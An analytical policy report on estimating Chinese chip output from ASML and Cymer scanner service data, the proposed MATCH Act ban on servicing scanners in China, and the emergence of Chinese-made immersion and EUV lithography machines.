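Telemetry could in principle show how Chinese fabs divide immersion scanner time between 7 nm and 28 nm wafers, a split that is unknown and makes China's output hard to estimate. The logs would have to identify each wafer, because the two types differ in how often they return to the scanner. A count of total passes would not be enough, since 50 passes could be one 7 nm wafer or five 28 nm wafers. Tighter overlay corrections would suggest 7 nm production, but fabs can also use tight settings on mature chips.

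### Contracts that charge by the laser pulse

The best-documented activity data come from the lasers in DUV scanners. Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013, supplied most of these lasers. They produce light in short pulses, each of which wears the laser slightly. Those for immersion scanners fire up to 6,000 pulses a second, according to Cymer's *Form 10-K* for 2009.

Cymer introduced its OnPulse service contract in 2007. Chipmakers had previously paid for parts and labour as they needed them. *OnPulse Support Service* (2007) explains that the new contract combined all the costs of running the laser and included 24-hour remote monitoring. The customer's costs depended directly on the number of pulses the laser fired, and Cymer booked the revenue monthly on that basis. Cymer therefore knew, at least once a month, how much each laser had been used.

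A pulse count used for billing is probably more reliable than one kept only for maintenance. The customer would save money by under-reporting pulses and Cymer would earn more by over-reporting them, so each had a reason to check the other's number. To withhold its count, a fab would have to give up the contract and buy parts separately, and Cymer would see those orders instead.

Laser Focus World's *Cymer's OnPulse laserlife program covers 900 installed lithography light sources* describes a contract under which running costs rise and fall with wafer production. The contract spread quickly, and by the end of 2012 it covered more than 77% of Cymer's active production light sources. EtherCAT Technology Group's *Cymer* puts the company's total installed base at about 3,750.

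Cymer also supplied Nikon and Canon, so ASML may now hold pulse counts for some of its competitors' machines, unless Cymer keeps that information separate. If a fab uses lasers from Gigaphoton, Cymer's Japanese competitor, the laser service records go to Gigaphoton, and ASML has only the data from the scanner itself.

Investors could see a limited version of these data. In the second quarter of 2012, Cymer's total revenue fell from $150.5 million to $149.3 million, but its OnPulse revenue rose. Chief executive Bob Akins partly credited "higher gross pulses" and a larger share of pulses from argon fluoride lasers, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Cymer proves analysts wrong*. Argon fluoride lasers, which operate at 193 nm, print the more demanding DUV layers, so his comment indicated what kind of work was growing as well as how much.

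Cymer's accounts for the 2009 recession show how easily someone could misread such figures.

| Cymer revenue ($ million) | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New light sources | 245.8 | 157.7 | 68.9 |
| Replacement parts | 197.5 | 184.1 | 101.7 |
| Contracts and service agreements | 48.8 | 88.2 | 122.1 |
| Parts and contracts combined | 246.3 | 272.3 | 223.8 |

Cymer's parts revenue fell by 45% in 2009, but this overstates the drop in production because many customers were moving to OnPulse, which included their parts. Revenue from parts and contracts together fell by only 18%. The combined figure isn't an exact measure of activity either, because Cymer had promised OnPulse customers a lower price per pulse every year. Sales of new light sources fell by 56%, which made them the least accurate of the three measures of how busy fabs were.

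Cymer stopped publishing separate accounts after ASML took it over. ASML reports a single figure for all its service and upgrade revenue, so outsiders cannot track how many pulses Cymer's lasers fire.

### From worn laser chambers to wafers

Parts orders can also be used to estimate output. The main part that wears out in a DUV laser is the discharge chamber, where an electrical charge passes through gas to create the light. The number of wafer passes per chamber is:

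passes per chamber = chamber life in pulses ÷ pulses per pass

pulses per pass = fields per wafer × seconds of exposure per field × pulses per second

Suppose a scanner prints 96 fields on each wafer and the laser fires for 0.05 seconds on each field. At 6,000 pulses a second, one pass takes 28,800 pulses. This is well below the scanner's maximum. At 275 wafers per hour, each wafer takes 13.1 seconds, long enough for about 78,500 pulses if the laser never paused.

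If a chamber lasts 20 billion pulses, an assumed figure rather than a published rating, it can expose about 694,000 wafers before it needs replacing. A scanner making 3,000 passes a day would reach that number in 231 days.

An immersion scanner's laser has two chambers, one to create the pulse and one to amplify it, so both wear with every pulse. At 3,000 passes a day, the scanner needs about 3.2 replacement chambers a year. Cymer estimated in 2009 that a laser in production would need up to four a year, depending on use. The assumed chamber life is about right for lasers of that period, although scanners were slower then.

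The result is very sensitive to both inputs, as the next table shows.

| Chamber life | Passes at 28,800 pulses each | Passes at 57,600 pulses each |
|---|---|---|
| 15 billion pulses | 521,000 | 260,000 |
| 20 billion pulses | 694,000 | 347,000 |
| 40 billion pulses | 1,389,000 | 694,000 |

An outsider who knew only that a fab had replaced a chamber could misjudge the fab's output by a factor of five. Cymer kept extending the life of its chambers, so using an old figure for chamber life would lead to an underestimate. The number of pulses per pass also changes with the dose, although a fab that needs more light at each field can use stronger pulses instead of more of them. One of Cymer's lasers can run at 60 or 90 watts, which at 6,000 pulses a second means 10 or 15 millijoules per pulse, so the same number of pulses can deliver 50% more light.

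The vendor has an advantage because it knows the model of laser, its power setting and how long similar chambers have lasted. With pulse readings, it does not need to estimate chamber life, but it still needs to know the number of pulses per pass to convert pulses into wafers.

The number of replacement chambers a fab orders is a useful check on its output. If each ran 3,000 passes a day, the 15 immersion scanners expected at SMIC's first 7 nm fab would use about 47 chambers a year, and the fab would make about 23,000 wafers a month. If the fab ordered only 24 chambers in a year, it might be running at half that rate, using up a stockpile or fitting chambers that last twice as long.

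Returned parts can help show whether a fab is using the chambers it buys or stockpiling them. Cymer charged customers less for a new chamber if they sent back the old one, because it could reuse some of the metal. A worn chamber must have been used in a laser. Orders for optics offer a further check, since some of the laser's optics also deteriorate with exposure to the light. A fab that stockpiled chambers but not optics would order unusually many chambers relative to optics.

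Changes over time are easier to interpret than absolute numbers. If a fab keeps the same lasers and prints the same kinds of layer, a 30% rise in replacements means roughly 30% more pulses, whatever the true chamber life is. But part counts respond slowly to changes in activity. The SMIC fab in the example would replace about 12 chambers a quarter. If the timing were random, that number would often vary by three or four. The vendor would therefore notice a doubling of activity within a quarter but could easily miss a 10% increase, whereas a monthly pulse count would show both.

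### Collector mirrors in EUV scanners

In EUV scanners, the collector mirror wears out because tin from the plasma lands on it. As the mirror reflects less light, each exposure takes longer, until cleaning or replacing the mirror becomes worthwhile. In outline:

passes per collector = acceptable loss of reflectivity ÷ (loss per pulse × pulses per pass)

The timings of an older scanner, the NXE:3400C, give an estimate of the pulses per pass. At 30 mJ/cm² it spends about 16.5 seconds exposing each wafer. With 50,000 tin droplets a second, that is about 825,000 pulses. If the collector mirror loses 0.1% of its original reflectivity per billion pulses and the fab replaces it after a 30% loss, it would last 300 billion pulses, or about 364,000 passes. At Patel's rate of 67.5 passes per hour, including stoppages, the fab would need a new collector after about seven and a half months.

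The two wear figures are only illustrative. A fab also has more choice about when to replace a dirty mirror than a failed laser chamber. A chipmaker short of capacity may change the mirror early to recover speed, while one with idle scanners can tolerate a dirty mirror for longer. Replacement counts would then exaggerate the difference between busy and quiet periods. Longer-lasting mirrors would instead make a busy fleet look less active.

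ASML already appears to receive wafer counts for EUV, so it has little need to estimate them from collector replacements. The replacements are more useful for checking those counts. If a scanner's reported wafer count were low but it still needed new collectors at the normal rate, ASML would have reason to ask why.

### Service revenue as a public indicator

Outsiders can't see individual service records, but ASML publishes its total service and upgrade revenue every quarter. ASML (2025) calls this Installed Base Management sales and defines it as net service and field option sales. Field options are upgrades to machines that customers already own. The figures for the first half of 2026 come from ASML, and those for the second half from ASML's *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

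| Period | Service and upgrade revenue |
|---|---|
| 2025, full year | €8.2 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | €2.49 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | €2.76 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | €3.3 billion |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 (forecast) | €3.7 billion |
| 2026, full year (implied) | about €12.25 billion |

Revenue should therefore rise by about 49% in 2026. Scanner activity can't have grown nearly as fast, because ASML is adding about 65 machines to an EUV fleet of around 300. Many of its customers were also already short of capacity, so they had few idle scanners to restart.

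Upgrades account for much of the difference. Revenue in the third quarter was €400 million above ASML's forecast, and chief financial officer Roger Dassen said upgrades were the main reason. ASML doesn't report upgrades and maintenance separately, but suppose maintenance brought in €5 billion in 2025 and upgrades €3.2 billion. If maintenance grew by 15% in 2026, to €5.75 billion, upgrades would have to roughly double, to €6.5 billion, to produce the total.

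The timing of upgrades also distorts the link between service revenue and output. The customer pays for an upgrade once, but the scanner keeps its extra speed for years. If customers bought fewer upgrades in 2027, ASML's service revenue could fall while the fleet exposed more wafers than ever. An analyst who used revenue to measure output would wrongly conclude that output had fallen.

Service revenue can also understate activity because of warranties. Cymer typically covered new lasers for two years, so a new machine created service records well before it brought in much service revenue. If ASML's warranties work similarly, part of the growth in its service revenue reflects machines sold a few years earlier.

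Upgrade spending is more useful as a sign that fabs are short of capacity. A chipmaker with idle scanners has little reason to pay to speed them up. Dassen said upgrades give customers extra capacity quickly without more floor space, and chief executive Christophe Fouquet said customers expect demand to exceed their supply until at least 2028. The surge in upgrades therefore supports the assumption that most advanced fabs ran close to full in 2026.

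ASML's service revenue doesn't show where its machines are being serviced. The company expects China to provide about 20% of its total sales in 2026 but doesn't publish the country's share of service revenue. Even that figure would combine maintenance for old dry scanners with upgrades for the newest immersion models.

Each upgrade makes ASML's own records more precise, because the company knows which scanner became faster and by how much. ASML now says its current EUV machines can process 230 wafers per hour, up from the 220 it gave for 2025, and it plans to deliver immersion scanners capable of 330 in 2027.

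### Reports that ASML can disable scanners remotely

In May 2024, Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that ASML and TSMC could disable the world's most advanced chipmaking machines if China invaded Taiwan. The South China Morning Post carried the story as *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment if mainland China invades*. US officials had privately raised concerns about an invasion, according to the Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*. When the Dutch government asked ASML about the threat, the company reassured officials that it could disable TSMC's machines remotely. The Next Web's *Chip wars* (2024) and other outlets repeated the claim, but all these accounts rely on the same anonymous sources.

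If the reports are accurate, ASML does more than receive data from TSMC's EUV scanners. It must be able to send them a command, or they must have software that stops them when an expected signal doesn't arrive. A command would have to reach the machines before an invader cut the network connection. The software would still work after that, but it could also stop production during an ordinary network failure, which TSMC would be reluctant to risk.

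Neither method requires detailed production data, so ASML might be able to stop a scanner without knowing which chips it had printed that day. The reports are therefore good evidence of remote access to EUV machines, but weak evidence that ASML can see what TSMC does with them.

The reports also don't establish that ASML can remotely disable older immersion scanners. But Chinese fabs may suspect that it can, which would give them a reason to disconnect their machines and accept slower repairs. ASML could then receive less data from China.

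### Who can see the records

The chipmaker can see the most because it has both the scanner's logs and the production data that it doesn't share. Since it controls the network, it could also alter or delay the data it sends the vendor. Faking a consistent history would be difficult, though, because the wafer counts would have to match the pulse counts, the wear on returned parts and what engineers saw during their visits.

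ASML sees less of each fab but can compare many of them, which makes its records valuable. Chipmakers are cautious about sharing data with ASML because it also serves their direct competitors. If Samsung learned TSMC's scanner productivity from ASML, TSMC would probably share much less in future. ASML therefore has a strong commercial reason to publish only totals. Even a total can be revealing when it covers few machines. ASML had recognised revenue for only six High NA scanners by the end of 2025, so a customer that subtracted its own wafers from the total of 400,000 would learn a good deal about other customers' scanners.

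Licensing authorities know mainly what exporters tell them before a shipment. The Dutch government can see which controlled machines ASML wants to export and who the stated buyer is. Since January 2025, it has also required licences for certain measurement and inspection systems, so it learns more about the other equipment a fab is buying. A licence application doesn't show how many wafers a scanner exposes after it arrives.

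Governments can ask vendors for more information. ASML gave the House Select Committee sales data and later gave US officials a count of its EUV fleet, but both were summaries that didn't expose any customer's production data. Where a vendor stores its records may also matter, since US authorities could probably demand records held at Cymer's San Diego base without going through the Dutch government.

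Intelligence services might obtain service data secretly, by intercepting remote connections or recruiting an employee, though no public evidence shows that any has done so. An agency with such data would find it hard to use openly, because publishing a scanner's logs could reveal how it got them.

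## What happens when vendors are barred from servicing machines

American equipment makers stopped servicing machines in China's advanced fabs in October 2022. ASML still services its scanners there, and a bill before the US Congress would make it stop. A ban would probably reduce the number of chips these fabs make. ASML would also no longer be able to observe the machines, so outsiders could find it harder to tell how far output had fallen.

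### The American ban and the Dutch exception

The US rule of October 2022 restricts American citizens, residents and companies from supporting any equipment at a Chinese fab that makes advanced chips. McGuire testified that all US companies responded by ending on-site and remote maintenance at those fabs. ASML told its American staff to stop supporting customers in China, but its other employees could continue.

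ASML may already have lost some data because of the rule. If American staff at Cymer, its laser subsidiary in San Diego, stopped monitoring lasers at SMIC's advanced fabs in 2022, then either the company no longer receives pulse counts from those fabs or staff outside the United States now receive them.

The Netherlands controls servicing by licensing parts and support. In April 2024, the Biden administration was urging the Dutch to stop companies from servicing sensitive machines that Chinese customers had bought before Dutch controls took effect, according to Fortune (2024). In August, Bloomberg reported that the Dutch government would probably let some of ASML's service and parts licences lapse at the end of the year. *ASML CEO calls out US export curbs as "economically motivated"* (van Gerven, 2024) reported that prime minister Dick Schoof said he would weigh ASML's interests against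 the American request.

The plan had little visible effect. In November 2025, almost a year after those licences were due to expire, McGuire testified that companies from allied countries still had staff at advanced Chinese fabs, including SMIC's and Huawei's. The Dutch government presumably renewed most of the licences or let only minor ones lapse. According to TechSpot, US officials were still complaining in June 2026 that ASML had given technological support to SwaySure, the Shenzhen chipmaker with ties to Huawei's network.

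### What the MATCH Act would prohibit

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act is meant to close this gap. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced it in the House as H.R. 8170 on 2 April 2026, with cosponsors from both parties, and senators introduced a companion bill.

The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) defines servicing as "any servicing of equipment or components, whether in-person or remote". Its examples include calibration, diagnosis, software updates, training and process adjustments. An ASML engineer in the Netherlands who read a fault log from a covered fab and suggested a fix would therefore need a licence.

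The original bill covers every Chinese fab that makes advanced chips. It also covers any facility that SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong or the memory makers CXMT and YMTC own or have ever owned, whatever the facility makes. Existing foreign-owned fabs are exempt, so ASML could keep servicing scanners for Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC in China.

Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt matching controls, and US agencies could extend the deadline once by up to 90 days. If the allies did not comply, the United States would apply its own rules to their equipment, claiming jurisdiction on the basis of the American technology inside the machines. This method is known as the foreign direct product rule. Its current version exempts 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. The act would expire after five years.

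Accounts of the MATCH Act's servicing provisions differ because the text has changed. The House Foreign Affairs Committee reported in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that it approved an amended version on 22 April. The substitute text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is softer on what allies should do about servicing.

| Text | Exports to the listed fabs | Servicing at those fabs |
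|---|---|---|
| House bill as introduced | Licence required, applications refused | Licence required, applications refused |
| House committee's substitute | Licence required, with a presumption of refusal | Licence required, no stated policy of refusal |
| Senate bill as introduced | Licence required, applications refused | Licence required, applications refused |

The committee's change to the MATCH Act would let an allied government approve service case by case. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes the House and Senate versions as identical in substance, which is fair only for the two original bills.

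The original House bill names all immersion scanners as covered equipment, regardless of overlay. Baumgartner's June draft (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) uses the looser term "key chokepoint" equipment. In November, the pseudonymous lithography engineer @lithos_graphein (2026) still described the bill in *Lithography War* as banning sales of all immersion scanners to China, and the Senate version as also ending their servicing. By that account, the House softened the rules on servicing but not on sales.

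The MATCH Act was not law as of 5 December 2026. In July its supporters expected an amendment to add it to the Senate's annual defence bill (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). The two chambers still have to agree on one text, and that negotiation could decide whether service licences remain possible. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reported that Congress would probably take up the defence bill in December.

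The Dutch government opposes the MATCH Act, mainly because it would apply American law to Dutch exports. The foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the restrictions went much too far, though the cabinet was preparing for the bill to pass. Prime minister Rob Jetten planned to discuss it with Donald Trump at the G20 summit in mid-December (Nieuws.nl, 2026, *Jetten wil ASML bespreken met Trump op G20 in Miami*). He then announced a direct appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*).

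Dutch resistance could weaken a ban even after it became law. ChinaTalk describes how the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries in 1982 to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to resume, and Reagan withdrew the order within months. But ASML depends on American components, including Cymer's lasers, so it would struggle to defy the US government even if the Dutch government asked it to.

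### The case for a ban

Restrictions on sales don't affect the scanners China already has. @lithos_graphein estimates that about 350 immersion scanners are in operation there. This is plausible, since China bought roughly 230 to 260 between 2022 and 2025 and already had others. SMIC's advanced production uses perhaps 20 to 30 of them, so China could expand that production for years without importing another machine, as long as the existing ones keep working.

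SMIC South, which has China's largest 7 nm production line, has lost access to all American technology, but it has kept running, added capacity and improved its yields. McGuire credits tools and maintenance from allied countries, and ASML in particular. He thinks China probably could not operate its DUV scanners without ASML's service, but may be able to maintain its 7 nm production for the foreseeable future with it.

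According to ChinaTalk, ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at customers' fabs to calibrate machines, replace parts and prevent breakdowns. Some experts it cites suggest that all the machines would stop working within a year if the staff left. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, makes the more modest claim that the act could make Huawei's existing fleet obsolete within a few years.

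A ban could also hurt advanced chip production well before it affected mature production, even if every scanner kept running. The NXT:1980Fi only just meets the overlay limit for a 7 nm process. If poor calibration added a nanometre of error, the scanner could still print 28 nm chips but would ruin many 7 nm wafers. Multi-patterning makes this worse, because several passes have to line up within the same layer.

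Supporters also object that the current rules favor foreign companies. McGuire cites the House Select Committee's finding that ASML's and Tokyo Electron's revenue from Chinese entities that American companies can't sell to more than tripled between 2022 and 2024, while their total revenue from China grew by 50%. American toolmakers would benefit commercially from equal restrictions, and McGuire helped develop US export controls while in government. The predictions about scanners may still be right, but these interests are reasons to check them.

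### ASML's case against it

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, answered the proposal at an event held by the news outlet Semafor in November 2026. *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转* (王, 2026) reports his argument. Fouquet said that a manufacturer knows the condition of its machines accurately by maintaining them itself. If ASML left, he said, the scanners would not necessarily stop, but ASML would lose control of them. He guaranteed that somebody else would immediately start servicing them under another brand. He said this had already happened to some of ASML's peers, whose machines still run in working fabs.

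According to ChinaTalk, ASML hires most of its field engineers in China locally, and the industry often uses subcontractors. If ASML withdrew, many of these people would still live near the fabs and could do similar work for a new employer, probably for more money. But some specialised jobs require engineers from the Netherlands or elsewhere.

Replacing the parts would be harder. It is unclear whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could still deliver lasers to a fab that ASML could no longer enter. The original bill's definition of covered equipment includes components, but its effect would depend largely on how the United States and its allies enforced it. Beijing RSLaser, a Chinese company, might supply some replacements, and unauthorised suppliers already sell parts for many kinds of chipmaking machine. ChinaTalk nevertheless expects China to struggle most with lithography, and thinks losing ASML's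 machines could cripple the country's advanced chipmaking for some years.

@lithos_graphein worries more about what a Chinese company would learn. He estimates that the 350 scanners are worth over $25 billion, or about $71 million each, and Chinese engineers could study them part by part once ASML had gone. He considers the machine data even more valuable, because ASML uses it to improve its designs and the fabs cannot see it. If a domestic toolmaker took over the servicing and got past whatever protection ASML left on the machines, it could learn from the data how to build better scanners.

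A ban on sales and service would put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at stake, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Fouquet's argument is also in tension with what ASML told US officials in June, that an EUV scanner could not run secretly in China because the machines need constant servicing. Both can be true, since EUV scanners are more complex and China has no workforce experienced in running them, but each time ASML chose the account of servicing that suited it.

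Fouquet's argument also has an internal tension. The easier it is for others to take over servicing, the less control ASML has now, because a fab that disliked ASML's presence could already replace it. ASML's influence depends on being somewhat hard to replace, so its departure would reduce output to that extent.

### What happened after American toolmakers left

The American withdrawal is the closest we have to a test. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA make machines that deposit, etch and inspect films, and Chinese fabs had many of them in October 2022. Four years later, SMIC's advanced lines are still producing chips, so either its engineers kept the American machines running without official support or SMIC replaced them. This supports Fouquet's claim and is evidence against predictions that a fab stops soon after the vendor leaves.

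SMIC's experience is weaker evidence about scanners. Chinese suppliers already competed in etching and deposition, so SMIC had local alternatives and expertise for those machines, but in 2022 nobody in China could replace an ASML immersion scanner. ASML's continued presence may also have helped SMIC compensate for problems elsewhere, because a well-maintained scanner can correct some errors that other machines introduce.

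The American withdrawal was incomplete, too. According to McGuire, foreign subsidiaries of US toolmakers could sell some equipment to certain restricted fabs without a licence until December 2024. The US government had also approved some licences to supply SMIC. Fabs that could still buy new machines, and possibly parts, had an easier time than they would have under a complete ban.

The extent of the harm to SMIC is unknown because it doesn't publish how often its American machines break down or how many wafers they spoil. SMIC's yields are poor, which would fit with badly maintained equipment, but its difficult multi-patterning process would lower yields anyway.

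The Financial Times has reported that Chinese fabs are improving older ASML scanners with parts from outside suppliers. If that is right, independent engineers can already do more than basic repairs. But the fabs did this while ASML was still servicing machines in China, so the report does not show that they could manage without ASML's help.

### How quickly scanners might fail

There seem to be no published measurements of how immersion scanners deteriorate without servicing by their maker. The estimates of one year and a few years are opinions unsupported by failure data.

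Laser wear gives a rough estimate of how long scanners could run without vendor servicing. In the earlier example, a discharge chamber lasted 231 days on a busy scanner, and each laser has two. If nobody could get replacements, every laser in the fleet would stop within about eight months. This fits the warning that scanners would be inoperable within a year.

Fabs would have time to prepare, however, because the original bill's deadline and extension add up to 240 days. At the same rate of use, 350 scanners would need about 1,100 chambers a year, or about 730 in 240 days. To also store a year's supply for every scanner, fabs would have to buy 2.5 times as many chambers as usual in that time, and Cymer and Gigaphoton might not be able to make that many. Storing a year's supply for only the 30 scanners that print the most advanced wafers would take 95 extra chambers, an increase of 13%, which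 the vendors could easily fail to notice.

Chinese buyers used such a window in December 2024 to stock up on high-bandwidth memory. The MATCH Act was evidently written with similar buying in mind, since its original text requires agencies to describe their measures against stockpiling before they can extend the deadline.

Lasers are only one of the parts that wear out, so a calculation for the whole scanner needs an assumed rate of loss. If the fleet loses a fraction f of its capacity each year, the capacity left after t years is:

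remaining capacity = 350 × (1 − f)ᵗ

The next table gives the result as a number of fully working scanners. The last column shows the time until fewer than 30 remain. Thirty scanners can process about 45,000 advanced wafers a month if each wafer needs 60 passes.

| Capacity lost each year | Left after 1 year | Left after 3 years | Years until fewer than 30 remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 315 | 255 | 23 |
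| 30% | 245 | 120 | 7 |
| 60% | 140 | 22 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 35 | 0 | 1.1 |

The first two rows are consistent with Fouquet's position, and the last is consistent with the experts' prediction of failure within a year. The outcome depends almost entirely on an unpublished number.

The last column assumes that China would reserve its best scanners and spare parts for advanced logic. That would hurt its other chipmakers, including CXMT, which makes memory that AI processors also need. The column also does not account for declining accuracy, so a scanner could still count as working after it had become too inaccurate for 7 nm. Both simplifications make China look more resilient than it would be.

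A loss of about 30% a year seems a reasonable guess for the first few years, though the true figure could be much higher or lower. Chinese engineers already know the machines, and the example of American equipment makes a sudden collapse seem unlikely, but scanners have many parts that only ASML and its suppliers make. At that rate, a ban would barely affect advanced logic in the first year but would become a serious limit later, when China wants far more capacity than 45,000 wafers a month. Its target of 100,000 wafers a month would require 44 to 66 scanners.

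### Less output and less knowledge of output

A ban would affect both China's chip output and what others know about it, but not necessarily to the same degree. If scanners failed quickly, output would collapse, and the loss of records would hardly matter because there would be little to measure. If independent engineers kept nearly all the scanners running, output would barely change, but ASML would no longer know how much China was producing. Fouquet's warning therefore matters most if the ban fails to cut output, which is its main purpose.

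Outsiders can lose only the knowledge that ASML shares with them now. Very little of it seems to reach any government beyond the sales data and EUV count that ASML gave to Washington. Gore-Langton describes meetings in which the US commerce secretary raised his suspicion about an EUV scanner. Those meetings would hardly have been necessary if Washington received regular reports on the fleet. There is also no public evidence that ASML reports wafer counts from Chinese fabs to the Dutch government.

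Dutch licensing is a partial exception. Applications to supply parts or service should at least identify the customer and the goods, so Dutch officials probably know which fabs are maintaining controlled scanners. If the government stopped granting licences, companies would stop applying and officials would lose this information.

Losing ASML's records would therefore have almost no immediate effect on most outside observers, but they would lose the chance to obtain those records later through a law, a subpoena or an agreement. That chance is valuable, though less so than Fouquet suggests, because ASML has so far kept the detailed records to itself.

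Public estimates of wafer output would still become less reliable. Analysts who estimate output from the number of scanners assume that the machines are available about 95% of the time, which is reasonable while ASML maintains them. Three years into a ban, the working fleet could be anywhere from 22 scanners, at the table's 60% annual loss, to 255, at its 10% annual loss. This twelvefold range would add to the existing uncertainty about how many scanners print advanced chips.

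A count of scanners would still give a maximum for output, because a scanner's capacity doesn't rise when nobody monitors it. That maximum would be less reliable if independent upgrades made the scanners faster. A government that wanted only to limit China's output might accept this uncertainty, but it would be a much bigger problem for one that needed to know whether China was obeying a limit.

A service ban would also undermine other monitoring proposals. McGuire called for a ban and also endorsed the Select Committee's proposal for inspections by manufacturers, but a fab that gets no repairs from ASML has little reason to let ASML's inspectors in.

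### Licensed servicing with reporting duties

Governments could instead license ASML to service particular scanners at a named site, on condition that it reports each machine's location, the total number of wafers exposed and any change to the machine's configuration. The licence could permit repairs but prohibit upgrades to speed or overlay, so that servicing would maintain the fab's capacity without increasing it.

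Even a few numbers would help estimate a fab's production. In the earlier example of a 7 nm fab with 15 immersion scanners, a reported 1.37 million passes in a month would imply 23,000 to 34,000 wafers. A fall to 700,000 passes would mean that production had roughly halved, unless the fab had changed its process. The total would not reveal whether the wafers carried phone processors or AI chips.

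Licensing would also let the government threaten to suspend service if a scanner disappeared from its declared site, or if a fab declared as a 28 nm plant began buying upgrades suited to 7 nm. Under a complete ban, fabs would already have lost service, so they would lose nothing more by refusing to cooperate.

The drawback of allowing servicing is that it helps production continue. If McGuire is right, a ban on servicing the 20 to 30 scanners behind SMIC's advanced output would eventually stop production of tens of thousands of wafers a month. Supporters of a ban can reasonably ask why they should accept those chips in exchange for a better estimate of their number. Allowing servicing makes more sense if the scanners would last for years without it, because a ban would then lose that information for little reduction in output.

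Chinese fabs might refuse the terms. Wafer counts are commercially sensitive, and reporting them to a foreign government would look like espionage to Beijing. ASML's local engineers, many of them Chinese citizens, could be prosecuted for collecting the data. Customers elsewhere might also worry that ASML would one day report on them. The terms would have to be public and limited to a few totals, preferably with China's agreement. Otherwise, the fabs would turn to the independent engineers Fouquet described.

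Governments would also need a way to check ASML's reports, because US officials have accused the company of acting in bad faith. They could compare wafer counts with laser pulses and returned parts, and audit a sample of service visits. Under the House committee's wording, allies would be asked only to require a licence for servicing, so the Dutch government could attach these conditions to the licences it grants, whereas it would have to refuse all licence applications under the Senate's wording.

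## What becomes invisible when Chinese-made scanners replace imported ones

Outsiders would still have sales records for ASML's scanners in China if ASML stopped servicing them, but a Chinese-made scanner leaves no such record abroad. A state-owned company in Shanghai reportedly began producing immersion scanners in 2026, and published counts of its machines differ. These machines are too few to change estimates of China's total scanner capacity, but they could matter for advanced chips, which use only a small part of that capacity.

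### The first Chinese immersion scanners

In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion scanners. Reuters, citing one anonymous source, named the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group in a report carried by The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). The company planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, and the first were to go to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT.

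Aishengna has taken in teams from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up with ties to Huawei. All About Industries suggests that Yuliangsheng develops the machines and Aishengna manufactures them, which may be why reports credit the machines to different companies. According to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026), Aishengna had delivered its first five machines by 30 July. In September, sources told the Financial Times that Yuliangsheng would produce 12 by the end of the year, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* cites an unconfirmed report that three machines had been delivered for testing by late 2025.

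China could have as few as five domestic immersion scanners at the end of 2026 if these reports overlap completely and the higher target is missed, or as many as 20 if the reports don't overlap at all. By comparison, the published data put ASML's deliveries to China in 2024 at either 90 or 91.

Little is known about how well the machines work. They reportedly print 28 nm-class chips with single exposures and could reach 7 nm through multi-patterning. Tom's Hardware found no published throughput or overlay figures, and reports that the Financial Times compared the design to the NXT:1950i, an ASML model from about 2008. TrendForce says chipmakers are testing the scanner on simpler chips, whereas Techzine's *Huawei leads China's development of an ASML alternative* says SMIC is already using it with multi-patterning for 7 nm-level chips. These reports may describe different tests, but neither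 would show that the machine is ready for volume production. As JP Morgan's analysts pointed out, that depends on reliability over thousands of wafer runs.

The scanners also contain foreign parts. Delays at Japanese suppliers limited 2026 output to about five machines, according to Tom's Hardware, although another of its articles says it is unclear which Japanese parts the machines contain, if any. The projection lenses reportedly come from the German company Zeiss, but Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*). The Financial Times' sources suggested the lenses could come from China's second-hand market.

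If Yuliangsheng took the lens for its scanner from a working ASML immersion scanner, China's total number of working scanners did not change. An inventory of imports would still include the dismantled ASML machine, so adding the new scanner would count the same lens twice.

### The EUV prototype

China's EUV programme is much further from production. A December 2025 Reuters investigation, reproduced by SemiWiki, describes a prototype that former ASML engineers built in a Shenzhen laboratory. The machine fills nearly an entire factory floor and generates EUV light, but it had not produced a working chip at the time of the report. The government wants chips from it by 2028, though people involved considered 2030 more realistic.

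The prototype reportedly contains parts from older ASML EUV machines bought second-hand, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. That wouldn't contradict ASML's statement that it never shipped EUV components to China, because someone else could have resold them. But it makes the disposal records of the 26 retired EUV scanners more important.

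The light source is one of the main obstacles. A group at Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts, compared with roughly 600 for ASML's production machines. In October 2026, the start-up Langdao Silex showed a source that produced just over 15 watts and had 90% domestic components, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. With the same optics, a 15-watt source would take 40 times as long as a 600-watt one to deliver a given dose.

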